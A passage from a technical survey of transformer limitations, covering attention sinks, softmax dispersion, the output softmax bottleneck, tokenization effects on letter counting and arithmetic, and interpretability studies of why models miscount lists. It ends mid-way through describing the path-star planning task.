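The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* goes further than these experiments and lists hallucination among the problems that sinks make worse. One piece of evidence in this literature is an attack that exploits sinks to make image-reading models hallucinate, but it doesn't show how many false statements sinks cause in ordinary use. A direct test would compare hallucination rates in matched models with and without sinks. The experiments with replacements measured loss, perplexity and benchmark scores instead.

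### Why Softpick falls behind

Softpick removed sinks completely, so it should have helped most if sinks did serious harm. Zuhri and colleagues trained matched pairs of softmax and Softpick models at two sizes. At 340 million parameters, Softpick's final loss was within 0.004 of softmax's, benchmark scores were about equal, and the Softpick model lost less performance when compressed. At 1.8 billion parameters, Softpick's loss was 0.12 higher, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, was 43.5%, compared with 49.4% for softmax. The researchers used the same training settings for both functions, so better tuning might close some of the gap.

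They offered two explanations. One was that more attention heads die in larger models. At the end of training, 20.9% of heads in the 1.8-billion-parameter model produced almost no output, compared with 9.1% in the smaller one. The other, which they called underscoring, follows from Softpick's formula. A token with a negative score gets no weight but still adds to the denominator, so many irrelevant tokens can shrink the weight of a relevant one. Suppose the relevant token scores 3 and the others score −2. With 20 others, the relevant token gets a weight of 0.52 under Softpick and 0.88 under softmax. With 200 others, it gets 0.10 and 0.43.

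*Underscoring the Problem* (Sood, Singh and Bansal, October 2026) explains why the obvious repair, leaving negative scores out of the denominator, fails. Scores are random before training, so in every layer some positions have no positive scores. Their denominator becomes zero, and nearby positions have denominators so small that gradients exceed 10<sup>12</sup>. A model trained from scratch with this change learned nothing. Negative scores therefore keep training stable, even though they dilute attention.

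This explains the failure of the repaired versions but not of Softpick itself, which does train from scratch. Sood and colleagues also trained a variant that keeps the full denominator but ignores its negative part when computing gradients. At 230 million parameters, this variant had 23 dead heads, compared with 29 for Softpick. In inputs of about 1,000 tokens, it also found every passkey (a number hidden in filler text), while Softpick found none.

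They consider that result consistent with underscoring, since a 130-million-parameter Softpick model had retrieved 99.8% of the passkeys. But Zuhri and colleagues' 340-million-parameter Softpick model retrieved 94% at a similar length, so a steady decline with size is unlikely. Sood and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at each size, and chance differences between runs could account for the reversal. The largest models they trained from scratch had 230 million parameters, and the largest model they used was the existing 340-million-parameter Softpick model, which they trained further. The cause of the gap at 1.8 billion parameters is therefore still unknown.

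### Does attention thin out over long inputs?

Softmax also dilutes attention as irrelevant tokens accumulate. If one token scores 5 and the other *n* − 1 tokens score 0, the first one's weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+n-1}$$

If one relevant token has an attention score of 5 and every other token has a score of 0, softmax gives the relevant token a weight of 0.60 in a context of 100 tokens, 0.13 in 1,000 and 0.015 in 10,000. The relevant token still has by far the largest weight, but at 10,000 tokens the attention head's output is almost entirely an average of the irrelevant ones. To keep the weight at 0.60, the relevant token's score would have to rise from 5 to 9.6.

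Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this dispersion is inevitable if scores stay within fixed limits. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, every weight obeys

$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta} \le \alpha_k \le \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta}$$

so all weights shrink toward zero as *n* grows. They also showed that a trained transformer with a finite vocabulary always has such limits. Any head that attends to the whole input must therefore disperse eventually, however sharply it focuses on short inputs.

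The theorem may have little practical effect on some heads until inputs are very long. Veličković and colleagues measured δ, the spread of a head's attention logits, while Gemma 2B processed a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average over heads was 5.7, and a head with that spread could give a single token at most about 7% of its weight in a file of that length. But the largest spread was 14.8, enough to give one token more than 99%. If that head kept the same spread on longer inputs, it could still give one token half its weight among 2.6 million.

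"Softmax Is Not Enough" reports experiments in which attention spread out at lengths well within practical use. A small model with one attention head, trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, focused sharply on the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread toward an even distribution as the sets repeatedly doubled in size. Attention in the first layer of Gemma 2B also spread out when the model was asked for the maximum of longer and longer sequences. Longer lists may be harder for other reasons too, so showing that this spread causes wrong answers requires sharpening the attention and checking whether the answers improve.

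Attention is easy to sharpen in principle by lowering the softmax temperature, as in decoding. A temperature of zero would put all the weight on the highest-scoring token. But on inputs of unfamiliar length, the wrong token may score highest, and Veličković and colleagues warn that a zero temperature would then reduce accuracy. They propose adjusting the temperature to the input instead.

Scalable-Softmax, a related approach, multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Zuhri and colleagues included it in their passkey tests. At 3,075 tokens it found 87% of the passkeys, compared with 73% for ordinary softmax, but at 4,167 tokens it found 55% and softmax found 70.5%. At 4,986 tokens, every function they tried scored zero. Zuhri and colleagues attribute this to the models' training, which used no inputs longer than 4,096 tokens. When a chatbot misses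 a fact in a long document, the cause may likewise be the length of its training inputs rather than dispersion.

Attention can also become too concentrated. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) studied models that predict the output for a new input from example input-output pairs in the prompt. When the data differed from their training data, the models' predictions got worse and their attention narrowed. Neither flattening the softmax in a trained model nor training a new model with flatter attention restored performance.

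### The softmax bottleneck at the output layer

The complaint about the output layer concerns the number of dimensions available for expressing probabilities. In 2018, Yang, Dai and colleagues set it out in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. Imagine a table with a row for every possible context and a column for every token in the vocabulary, whose entries are the logarithms of the correct probabilities. A model builds its version of the table from two smaller ones: *H*, with a vector of length *d* for each context, and *W*, with a vector of length *d* for each token. Softmax then subtracts one number from each row to make the probabilities sum to one. With *c* for the column of those numbers and **1** for a column of ones,

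$$\log P = HW^{\top} - c\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(\log P) \le d+1$$

The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. A model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens but vectors of only 4,096 numbers. If the correct table has a rank above 4,097, the model can't reproduce it exactly, however long it is trained.

In an extreme case, the vectors have only one dimension and three tokens have output weights of −1, 0 and 1. Each token's score is its weight times a single number *h*. The third token scores highest if *h* is positive, and the first scores highest if *h* is negative. Greedy decoding could therefore choose the middle token only in a tie, when *h* is 0.

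The limit on rank known as the "softmax bottleneck" comes from combining softmax with short vectors, so the name overstates softmax's role. Lengthening the vectors raises the limit without changing softmax. Yang and colleagues instead averaged the outputs of several softmaxes, which removes the limit without longer vectors. This improved perplexity on three standard datasets, by more than 5 points on the largest. Their models were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and better perplexity doesn't necessarily mean readers would notice better text.

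Later work found that the worst consequence, a token that can never have the highest score, is rare. In 2022, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez searched 150 public language and translation models for such tokens and found them in only 13. Those tokens were so infrequent that they were unlikely to affect quality. Even when every token can have the highest score, a model can still get the probabilities slightly wrong, which matters more when it samples than when it always takes the top token.

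The clearest sign of harm comes from small models. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot reported in 2024 that models with vectors shorter than about 1,000 numbers, much shorter than those in large models, tend to get worse late in pretraining, and traced this to the bottleneck. But these models are narrow throughout, so parts other than the output layer also have limited capacity.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson et al., 2023) came closest to measuring an effect on text itself. It used the known structure of the bottleneck to work out which unlikely tokens a program could safely keep when sampling. In pilot studies, human raters preferred this method to ordinary probability cutoffs, but only when sampling stayed close to greedy decoding. Correcting for the bottleneck during decoding may therefore improve some text slightly without changing the softmax.

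## Does tokenization cause spelling and arithmetic errors?

Tokenization contributes to both spelling and arithmetic errors, but the share of errors it accounts for varies widely. Regrouping digits removed more than 90% of the addition errors of two older GPT models, while giving another model individual letters removed only about a fifth of its letter-counting errors.

### Counting letters without seeing them

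A model that receives "strawberry" as three tokens can still work out how many r's it has. Suppose the tokens are "str", "aw" and "berry". They contain one, zero and two r's, so the word has 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proves that this works for any text that its tokens spell out when joined together:

$$\#_a(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \#_a(z_i)$$

Here #<sub>*a*</sub> is the number of times the letter *a* occurs, *x* is the text and *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z<sub>n</sub>* are its tokens. The vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token and add them up. Counting is therefore still possible with coarse tokens, but it is harder because the model has to know how each token is spelled and then add the counts.

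A model could fail at either step. Boman cites a comparison of several models in which errors were more closely associated with a word's length, its number of tokens and how often the letter was repeated than with how common the word was, which had little to do with them. Repeated letters could make counting harder even for a model that saw every letter.

### Do models know how their tokens are spelled?

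Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked for letter counts inside Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Linear probes at a word's last token predicted how often a given letter occurred in the word with over 80% accuracy in most layers. But when the models answered questions whose correct answers were 1, 2 or 3 equally often, they scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Larger models did no better, and instruction-tuned ones reached only about 40%.

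Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the right count but their last layers then suppress it. In one Qwen model, the attention heads of the final layer shifted about 9% of the probability away from the correct answer, and the small network after them shifted another 8%.

The probes are weaker evidence than they seem. Datta and colleagues tested them on new words, which rules out memorized answers, but the probes may have relied on other features, such as a word's length. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on words matched only for length, a predictor using just the number of repeated letters in each word gave the right count 59% of the time. After the researchers also matched the words for repeated letters, its accuracy fell to 27%, no better than always giving the most common answer.

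The suppression may not be specific to letters, since McGrath and colleagues saw something similar when a model recalled facts. Datta and colleagues did not try to repair the errors, so we don't know whether weakening the last layers would produce correct counts or different mistakes.

### Showing a trained model the letters

A cleaner test than typing spaces between the letters is to keep the text the same and cut it differently, for example by feeding the model "c", "a" and "t" instead of "cat". Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, did this with three instruction-tuned models that had never met such divisions in training. On 20 benchmarks, the models kept much of their usual performance:

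| Model | Text cut at random | Text cut into single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

A model that can read "c", "a", "t" as "cat" must have learned something about how the word is spelled. But showing Llama single characters raised its accuracy at counting letters only from 66.5% to 73.5%, which left about four fifths of the errors. On CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and word edits, it lowered Llama's score from 68.0% to 52.7%. Llama had little practice at reading single characters, so this test may underestimate how well it would spell if it had trained on them.

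Models that reason before they answer can write out a word's letters, which makes the letters visible to them. Their success on the plain "strawberry" question may also come partly from memory. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers trained some models on that question. In November 2025, Gemini answered incorrectly when the word had an extra "r" and the question had an added parenthesis.

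Letter counting was still not fully reliable in September 2026. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on counting letters in "raspberry", three made-up words and a word that did not contain the letter being counted. The models' written reasoning often counted the letters correctly, "1...2...3", before the final answer gave a different number. Tokenization can't explain these errors, because the model had already found the letters. The mistake was in counting or reporting them, and models also miscount lists of whole items.

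### Regrouping the digits

The evidence against tokenization is much stronger for arithmetic. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cut long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. In the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the groups were:

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
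| Answer | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

When digits are grouped from the left, "830" is in units of ten thousand but "118" is in units of a hundred thousand, so the model can't simply add matching groups. Grouping from the right makes the groups line up.

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, wrote numbers with commas to force the tokenizer to group digits in threes from the right. On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

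Commas might instead help because numbers with commas are common in ordinary text. Singh and Strouse tested this with unusual separators such as "#", which worked about as well. Commas also add tokens, which gives the model more computation. But adding separators from the left produced the same number of tokens and did not help. Adding spaces around the plus and equals signs did not help either. These controls test how tokenization is supposed to affect arithmetic, as well as whether it does.

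The errors also point to misaligned groups. With the standard grouping, GPT-3.5 was about 94% accurate (56 errors in 900 problems) when the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added. When the answer was longer than both numbers, as in the example above, accuracy fell to 8.25%. In wrong answers with the right number of digits, the first three digits were always correct and the fourth was always wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference, although people tend to find carrying hard. When GPT-3.5 first repeated the problem with commas, it did almost as well as when it was given the commas from the start, so it could convert between the groupings but didn't do so unless prompted.

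The effect weakened in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suspect that larger models are better at overcoming a poor grouping, and that Turbo was smaller. Zheng and colleagues later found the same effect in Llama 3.1 8B without adding separators to the text. Llama's accuracy on ten-digit additions and subtractions rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when they grouped the digits from the right, so the standard grouping accounted for only about half of its errors.

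Some developers avoided the problem by giving every digit its own token, as in PaLM, Mistral and the first two generations of Llama. Singh and Strouse point out that the best experiment would be to train models that differ only in their tokenizer. They tested only models that were already trained, and a model trained on misaligned groups might still learn to add reliably with enough training.

### Training models on bytes

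For spelling, researchers have trained models with and without coarse tokens. A byte-level model reads and writes bytes, and an English letter is one byte. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, compared such models with subword models, which use ordinary tokens, at five sizes. The byte models were nearly perfect on CUTE:

| Parameters | Subword model | Byte model |
|---|---|---|
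| 200 million | 69.9% | 99.2% |
| 1 billion | 76.4% | 99.6% |
| 3 billion | 80.8% | 99.9% |

The smallest byte model beat a subword model 15 times its size. But the byte models also had a training method and embeddings that the subword models lacked, and they did more computation because text takes up about four times as many positions in bytes as in subwords.

Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, help separate the effect of access to letters from that of extra computation. They pretrained small 12-layer models and then trained them further on 500 examples of each CUTE task. The byte model scored 94.0% and the subword model 35.5%. Another model that read bytes, but had ten layers that worked only at the level of whole words, scored 0.0%, so having letters in the input is not enough to do well on these tasks.

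Edman and Fraser then let attention in those ten layers work on bytes, which raised the score to 64.0%. Instead letting only the small networks after attention work on bytes, which also adds computation, raised it to just 1.4%. In these models, then, attention's access to individual letters in most layers mattered most. A model with twice as many layers and four times as much pretraining text scored 91.6% with 18 of its 24 layers at word level, so this obstacle shrinks with scale.

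How much the tokenizer matters also depends on the training data. Edman and Fraser trained the 12-layer models either on CUTE examples alone or on a mixture in which those examples made up only 1%:

| | CUTE examples only | 1% CUTE examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Byte model** | 94.0% | 31.2% |
| **Subword model** | 35.5% | 23.1% |

Switching from subwords to bytes added 58.5 points with concentrated spelling practice but only 8.1 points with diluted practice. This supports the idea that coarse tokens cause spelling errors in combination with other conditions. However, with diluted practice, a small model that received every letter as input still spelled almost as badly as one that used subwords.

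Developers have good reasons to keep coarse tokens. Edman and Fraser's 12-layer byte and subword models averaged about the same on general benchmarks (41.2% and 42.4%), but the subword model trained 2.2 times as fast and ran 2.8 times as fast. Wang and colleagues found that byte models did better on general text tasks than subword models with the same number of parameters, but subword models predicted text better for the same training computation. When they passed the text through a subword model's layers four times, most of the byte model's advantage at predicting text disappeared.

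*Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle, 2026) investigated where subword models' efficiency comes from by adding features of subword training, one at a time, to a byte model with 1.7 billion parameters. Packing four times as much text into each early training step helped substantially, and so did marking where subwords begin. Making the model predict whole subwords made it worse. Subword tokens thus speed up learning partly by compressing the text, and this compression also hides the letters from the model.

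### Swapping only the tokenizer

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 models with different existing tokenizers but the same architecture, data sources and starting values. They tested how well the models coped with misspellings, typing errors, unusual formatting and other changes to simple multiple-choice questions in five languages. Their measure is the share of a model's original accuracy that it loses:

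$$\text{drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy on original} - \text{accuracy on altered}}{\text{accuracy on original}}$$

The byte model lost only 4% of its accuracy on English questions with spelling errors, while the model with the Tekken tokenizer lost 18%. Averaged across all kinds of change, however, the most robust model used TokenMonster, a tokenizer with 32,000 tokens learned only from English. That model lost 17%, compared with 22% for the byte model and 27% for the worst model. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that TokenMonster helps by splitting the same word more consistently. Enlarging a model from 300 million to 7 billion parameters while keeping the same tokenizer reduced the average loss only from 26% to 22%.

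These results show that tokenizers affect how models handle misspelled text, which is a different skill from counting letters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, which was about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte model and 471 for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount of text did not explain the differences in robustness.

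Swapping a whole tokenizer still changes several things at once. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained models with 1.27 billion parameters under 46 tokenizer configurations and measured how closely each tokenizer's digit groups matched thousands and millions. Models whose tokenizers grouped digits better tended to score worse on BLiMP, a test of English grammar (correlation −0.51), though digit grouping is unlikely to affect grammar. Meister traced the pattern to five tokenizers built with the UnigramLM algorithm. All five gave each digit its own token, and their models did well on BLiMP, probably because of something else about UnigramLM. The tokenizer with perfect digit grouping led to an average grammar score.

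### Why tokenizer comparisons mislead

Even the yardstick can favor one tokenizer. Researchers often compare models by bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. It divides the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens, and many papers therefore call it independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, show that it isn't. For an untrained model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability,

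$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \log_2 V$$

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. A model that reads single bytes has a vocabulary of 256 and scores 8. A model with 65,536 tokens that average four bytes each scores 16/4 = 4. Neither model has learned anything, but the second has a better score because its tokenizer already stores common strings. On English web text, untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000. On Hindi the best size is 504, and on Russian it is 117,000.

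Untrained models with different tokenizers assign different probabilities to the same text. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that any metric that scores these models equally must either ignore some differences between correct and incorrect predictions or give identical predictions different scores.

An alternative metric, the unigram-normalized loss, compares each model with a baseline that predicts tokens using only how common each one is. Tao and colleagues supported this metric in 2024 by reporting that its correlation with bits per character, a close relative of bits per byte, was 0.989. But their models ranged from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, and larger models did better on both metrics. When Schaeffer and Koyejo controlled for model size, the correlation fell to 0.057. The best vocabulary size in the same data also differed between the two metrics.

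Bits per byte is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Among TokEval's trained models, its correlation with scores on four benchmarks ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, whereas a useful measure would have a strongly negative correlation. The benchmark scores are noisy too. Meister had trained two models for each of 17 configurations, so Schaeffer and Koyejo could estimate how much scores vary by chance. The spread across tokenizers was only 1.2 to 2.4 times the spread between repeated runs. For GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the ratio was 1.4, so a small difference between two tokenizers on that test may easily be due to chance.

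These problems weaken broad claims that one tokenizer makes a better model than another. They matter less for the results on CUTE, which measures spelling directly. Wang and colleagues' byte models led by 19 to 29 points at all five sizes, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

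## Why do models miscount the items in a list?

Chat models often miscount short lists of common words, although many of these words are single tokens and the task requires no spelling. Researchers first blamed the way the list enters the model. Several papers in 2026 argued instead that the right count is present inside the model but doesn't reach the answer, and they blamed different components. Each explanation fits only some models and tasks.

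### Explanations that blame the input

According to the tokenization account, models count badly when tokens don't match the items being counted. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, asked GPT-4o mini to count the a's in strings of 10 to 20 a's and b's. When the model reasoned step by step, it was right 45.7% of the time on plain strings, whose letters the tokenizer merges. Adding quotation marks and commas so that each letter had its own token raised this to 96.8%. When the model answered immediately, the same change raised accuracy only from 30.1% to 50.7%, so separate tokens helped more when the model reasoned step by step.

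Another proposed explanation is that softmax spreads attention more thinly as a list grows. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. Suppose one sequence ends in a run of identical tokens, and another is the same but with one more copy of that token. They proved that if information about position fades with distance, the model's final vectors for the two sequences become arbitrarily similar as the sequences grow. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, the model eventually can't tell the sequences apart. When they had Gemini 1.5 count long runs of ones, its most common answer by far was 100, which suggested that it was estimating.

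The length of the model's vectors may matter too. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) found that small transformers trained to count did no better than guessing once their vocabulary was sufficiently larger than the length of their vectors.

If the input prevents a model from forming an accurate count, different models should fail in similar ways. Longer lists and lists whose items break into more tokens should also be harder to count.

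### A late block that changes the answer

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (May 2026), Venkatesh gave five small models a list of ten "apple"s separated by spaces and asked how many times the word appeared. Each "apple" was one token. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, and the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 answered correctly. On average, attention was spread over the list about as evenly in Qwen2.5 1.5B, which failed, as in Qwen2.5 3B, which succeeded.

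Venkatesh's linear probes predicted the number of repetitions almost perfectly from every layer of Llama 1B after the embedding layer. But a longer list also makes a longer prompt, so the probes may have detected prompt length instead of a count. Each probe was also fitted on only 13 prompts.

To trace the wrong answer, Venkatesh applied the model's output layer to the vectors at intermediate layers, a method called the logit lens. In the three failing models, the wrong number came from a feed-forward block, the small network that follows attention, and became fixed at 85–93% of the network's depth. In Llama 1B, the highest-scoring number was 12 before this block and 8 after it.

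Venkatesh concludes that the block overwrites a correct count. However, the number that scored highest before the block, 12, was also wrong, and it scored highest for every list tested from 8 to 15 words. In Llama 3B, the block changed 10 to 14, but 10 also scored highest before the block for lists of 11 and 12 words.

Removing the block had different effects in the two Llama models. The table shows the models' answers after Venkatesh set the block's output to zero in Llama 1B and replaced it with its average output on lists of different words in Llama 3B.

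| Words in list | Llama 1B, intact | Llama 1B, block zeroed | Llama 3B, block averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

Zeroing the block in Llama 1B fixed no errors and made the one correct answer wrong. Zeroing it in Llama 3B gave the right count for three of the six list lengths and a count off by one for the others. The block therefore affects the answer in both models, but zeroing it reveals a count close to the true one only in Llama 3B.

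The error also depended on format. Llama 3B counted correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, and with some rewordings of the question. Llama 1B still answered 8 for comma-separated words, but counted ten repeated 1s or 0s correctly. Venkatesh used one prompt per condition when analyzing the networks, so it is hard to know how general these triggers are.

### A count that the output layer doesn't read

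Also in May 2026, Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, proposed that models store the count in a form that their output layer can't use. The output layer scores each token *k* by multiplying the token's vector *w<sub>k</sub>* with the model's final vector *h*. Suppose *h* consists of a part *h*<sub>0</sub> that doesn't depend on the count and a direction *c* that grows with the count *n*. Then

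$$w_k \cdot h = w_k \cdot h_0 + n\,(w_k \cdot c)$$

If *w<sub>k</sub>* and *c* are at right angles, the last term is zero and the count has no effect on the token's score. Garcia studied Pythia, Mistral and Qwen3 models with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters. Probes recovered the count almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between the count direction and the digit vectors never exceeded 0.032 in absolute value. In Qwen3 8B it averaged 0.016, about the same as for random directions (0.013).

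Garcia then retrained only Qwen3 8B's output vectors for the digits 1 to 9. When the model could choose only among those digits, its accuracy at counting things mentioned in a passage rose from 13.7% to 60.7%, and its accuracy at counting list items rose from 57.7% to 99.2%. But when the model could write any token, the retrained version scored 0% on the passages, compared with 7.2% for the original. Garcia therefore presents the retraining as a diagnostic test, not a practical fix.

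A larger intervention did work in ordinary generation. When Garcia trained small additions to the weights that compute attention's queries and values, accuracy on a mix of counting and addition problems reached 83.1%. He takes this as evidence that attention has to carry the count toward the output more effectively.

Some of Garcia's other results weaken this explanation. In a comparison with one run per method, training additions to the feed-forward blocks alone gave 96.0% counting accuracy, while training the queries and values gave 63.5%. Yet the correct digit was much less readable in the feed-forward version, by Garcia's logit-lens measure. On varied everyday prompts, the original Qwen3 8B gave the right digit 88.7% of the time, although the count direction was just as poorly aligned with the digit vectors (0.015). Since the misalignment is also present when the model counts well, it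 can't by itself explain why the model fails.

The two explanations are compatible. If the digit scores depend little on the count, a late block could easily give some default number the highest score, and removing the block might just leave another wrong number with the highest score, as happened in Llama 1B. But Venkatesh and Garcia studied different models and mostly different tasks. To test whether the two mechanisms operate together, a researcher could remove the late block and retrain the digit vectors in the same model, separately and in combination.

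### Seven models, different mistakes

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, September 2026) tested seven chat models on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. Some lists contained common words and others contained random strings such as "7nyh5". In the longest lists, the random strings took about four times as many tokens per item as the words.

| Model | Common words | Random strings | Typical error on common words |
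|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | A nearby even number |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | A nearby even number |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | Mostly too high |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 45% | 70% | An even number, usually too low |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | A nearby even number |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | One of a few mid-sized numbers |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | Too low |

Every model counted the random strings better, so more tokens did not make these lists harder. Accuracy also did not fall steadily with length, although diluted attention would predict that it should. Qwen 32B was right on every list of 10 common words, 5% of those with 11 and 75% of those with 12. It usually answered 12 for lists of 11 and tended to answer 14 for lists of 15.

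Ait Hou and colleagues caution that random strings are also more distinctive than common words. That could make them easier to keep apart, which may outweigh any harm from the extra tokens. They also found that adding filler text before the list made little difference, but point out that this doesn't test whether the items compete with one another for attention. Dilution could still contribute to the errors while something else produces the preference for even numbers.

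When the models answered incorrectly, linear probes still recovered the true count 85–96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. This doesn't mean the models use that count or contain a general-purpose counter. When Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen 32B on lists of up to ten items, it predicted about ten for every longer list and was never right.

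Models did far better when they had to enumerate the items before giving the total. Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo scored 97–100% this way on lists of 10 to 15 items.

Post-training probably amplifies Qwen's preference for even numbers. On common words, the base version of Qwen 32B was already 47 percentage points more accurate on even-length lists than on odd-length ones, and the chat version was 77 points more accurate. Ait Hou and colleagues could not determine what in the training data started this preference, or whether the differences between model families come from the tokenizer, the chat format or the training.

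### The fix that failed to transfer

Qwen and Gemma 27B often make the same mistake on odd-length lists, but one repair worked much less often in Gemma. In Qwen 32B, the logit lens showed the correct digit leading in the middle layers and falling behind late in the network. Ait Hou and colleagues tried multiplying the output of one late feed-forward block by −0.5, which reverses its effect and halves its size. They chose the best layer using half of the odd-length failures and tested it on the other half. This repaired 25% of the failures in Qwen 14B and 20% in Qwen 32B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B.

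An earlier trial gave much better results. On only eight failures per model, the method seemed to fix six in Qwen 32B and about 69% in Gemma. Those figures were too high because the researchers chose the best layer using the same failures they used to measure success.

Even in Qwen, the repair did more harm than good. In one sweep on Qwen 32B, it fixed 84 cases and broke 182. Another method added the difference between the average activations for the right and wrong counts. It fixed 28–43% of the failures in all three models, but in Gemma it cut accuracy from 100% to 35% on a sample of lists the model had previously counted correctly. Both methods seem to change which numbers the model tends to output more than they restore its ability to count.

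The block repair fixed 28% of the failures in Mistral Small, although the researchers had expected it to do almost nothing there. They expected this because the repair had seemed most useful in models whose wrong answers clustered on a few numbers, and Mistral Small's errors were more spread out.

These results show that this repair needs to be tested on each new model, even if the errors look the same. A late overwrite in Gemma is still possible. A different intervention might reverse it, or other parts of the network might compensate when one block changes, as McGrath and colleagues found for factual recall.

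### When the count itself is unclear

The idea that a model has the right count but can't express it is a weaker explanation for errors on longer inputs. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items and looked for the length at which each stopped being right most of the time. The median was 50 items and the maximum was 627, with Claude Fable 5 reaching 317.

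They also probed six open-weight models. On lists that mixed the target item with other symbols, the probes could read the count separately from the total length, so they were not just detecting length. But only three of the six models gave the correct count less often than the probes recovered it. When lists of identical items exceeded a model's limit, the probes could not read an exact count from any tested layer, which suggests that there was no exact count left for a late block to overwrite.

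Dai and Fan also tested whether the models use the information that probes can read. Changing it at the last position of the prompt had almost no effect on the answer. Changing it at every item's position in the middle layers shifted the answer in three models but not in the other three.

The input still affects how high a model can count. One leading model counted a's up to 89 when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs. But across 16 models and 11 formats, the choice of model accounted for 77% of the variation in the limit and the format for only 6%. Among the six open-weight models, whose limits were closer together, the shares were 39% and 30%. Mixed lists were harder than lists of identical items, which is evidence against Barbero and colleagues' repeated-token problem as the main cause of these limits.

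Written reasoning helped a lot with short lists of words, but it did not change the median limit across 77 models that could run with or without it. Dai and Fan suggest that when all the items are identical, a model can't connect a running total in its notes to a particular place in the list.

Reasoning helps when the items are distinct and scattered through a long text. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid ten records in passages of about 10,000 tokens. They tried to predict from Qwen3 8B's activations how many records it had processed so far. Their predictions were correct 46% of the time when the model answered directly and 98% when it listed the records in its reasoning.

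Attention also mattered more in this task than it seemed to in Venkatesh's short lists. When Shan and colleagues switched off 32 attention heads that attended to many records at once, Qwen's direct answers changed by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% when they switched off random heads in the same layers. The older suspicion that models fail to form a clean count therefore has better support for long texts than for short lists.

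## Does next-token training prevent planning?

Many of the models that miscounted lists seemed to have the right number but failed to output it. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that planning can fail earlier, because on some tasks next-token training never teaches a model to plan. Their example is a puzzle that is easy to solve backwards, but models they trained on 200,000 examples did no better than guessing. Later experiments reproduced the failure, but also found that next-token training can succeed after small changes to the puzzle.

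### The path-star task

In the path-star task, several arms of equal length lead away from one start node. Here is a graph with three arms that start at node 12:

- 12 → 7 → 31 → 5
- 12 → 40 → 18 → 26
- 12 → 9 → 3 → 22

The model doesn't see the arms laid out like this. It receives the individual steps, called edges, in random order, followed by the start node and a target node:

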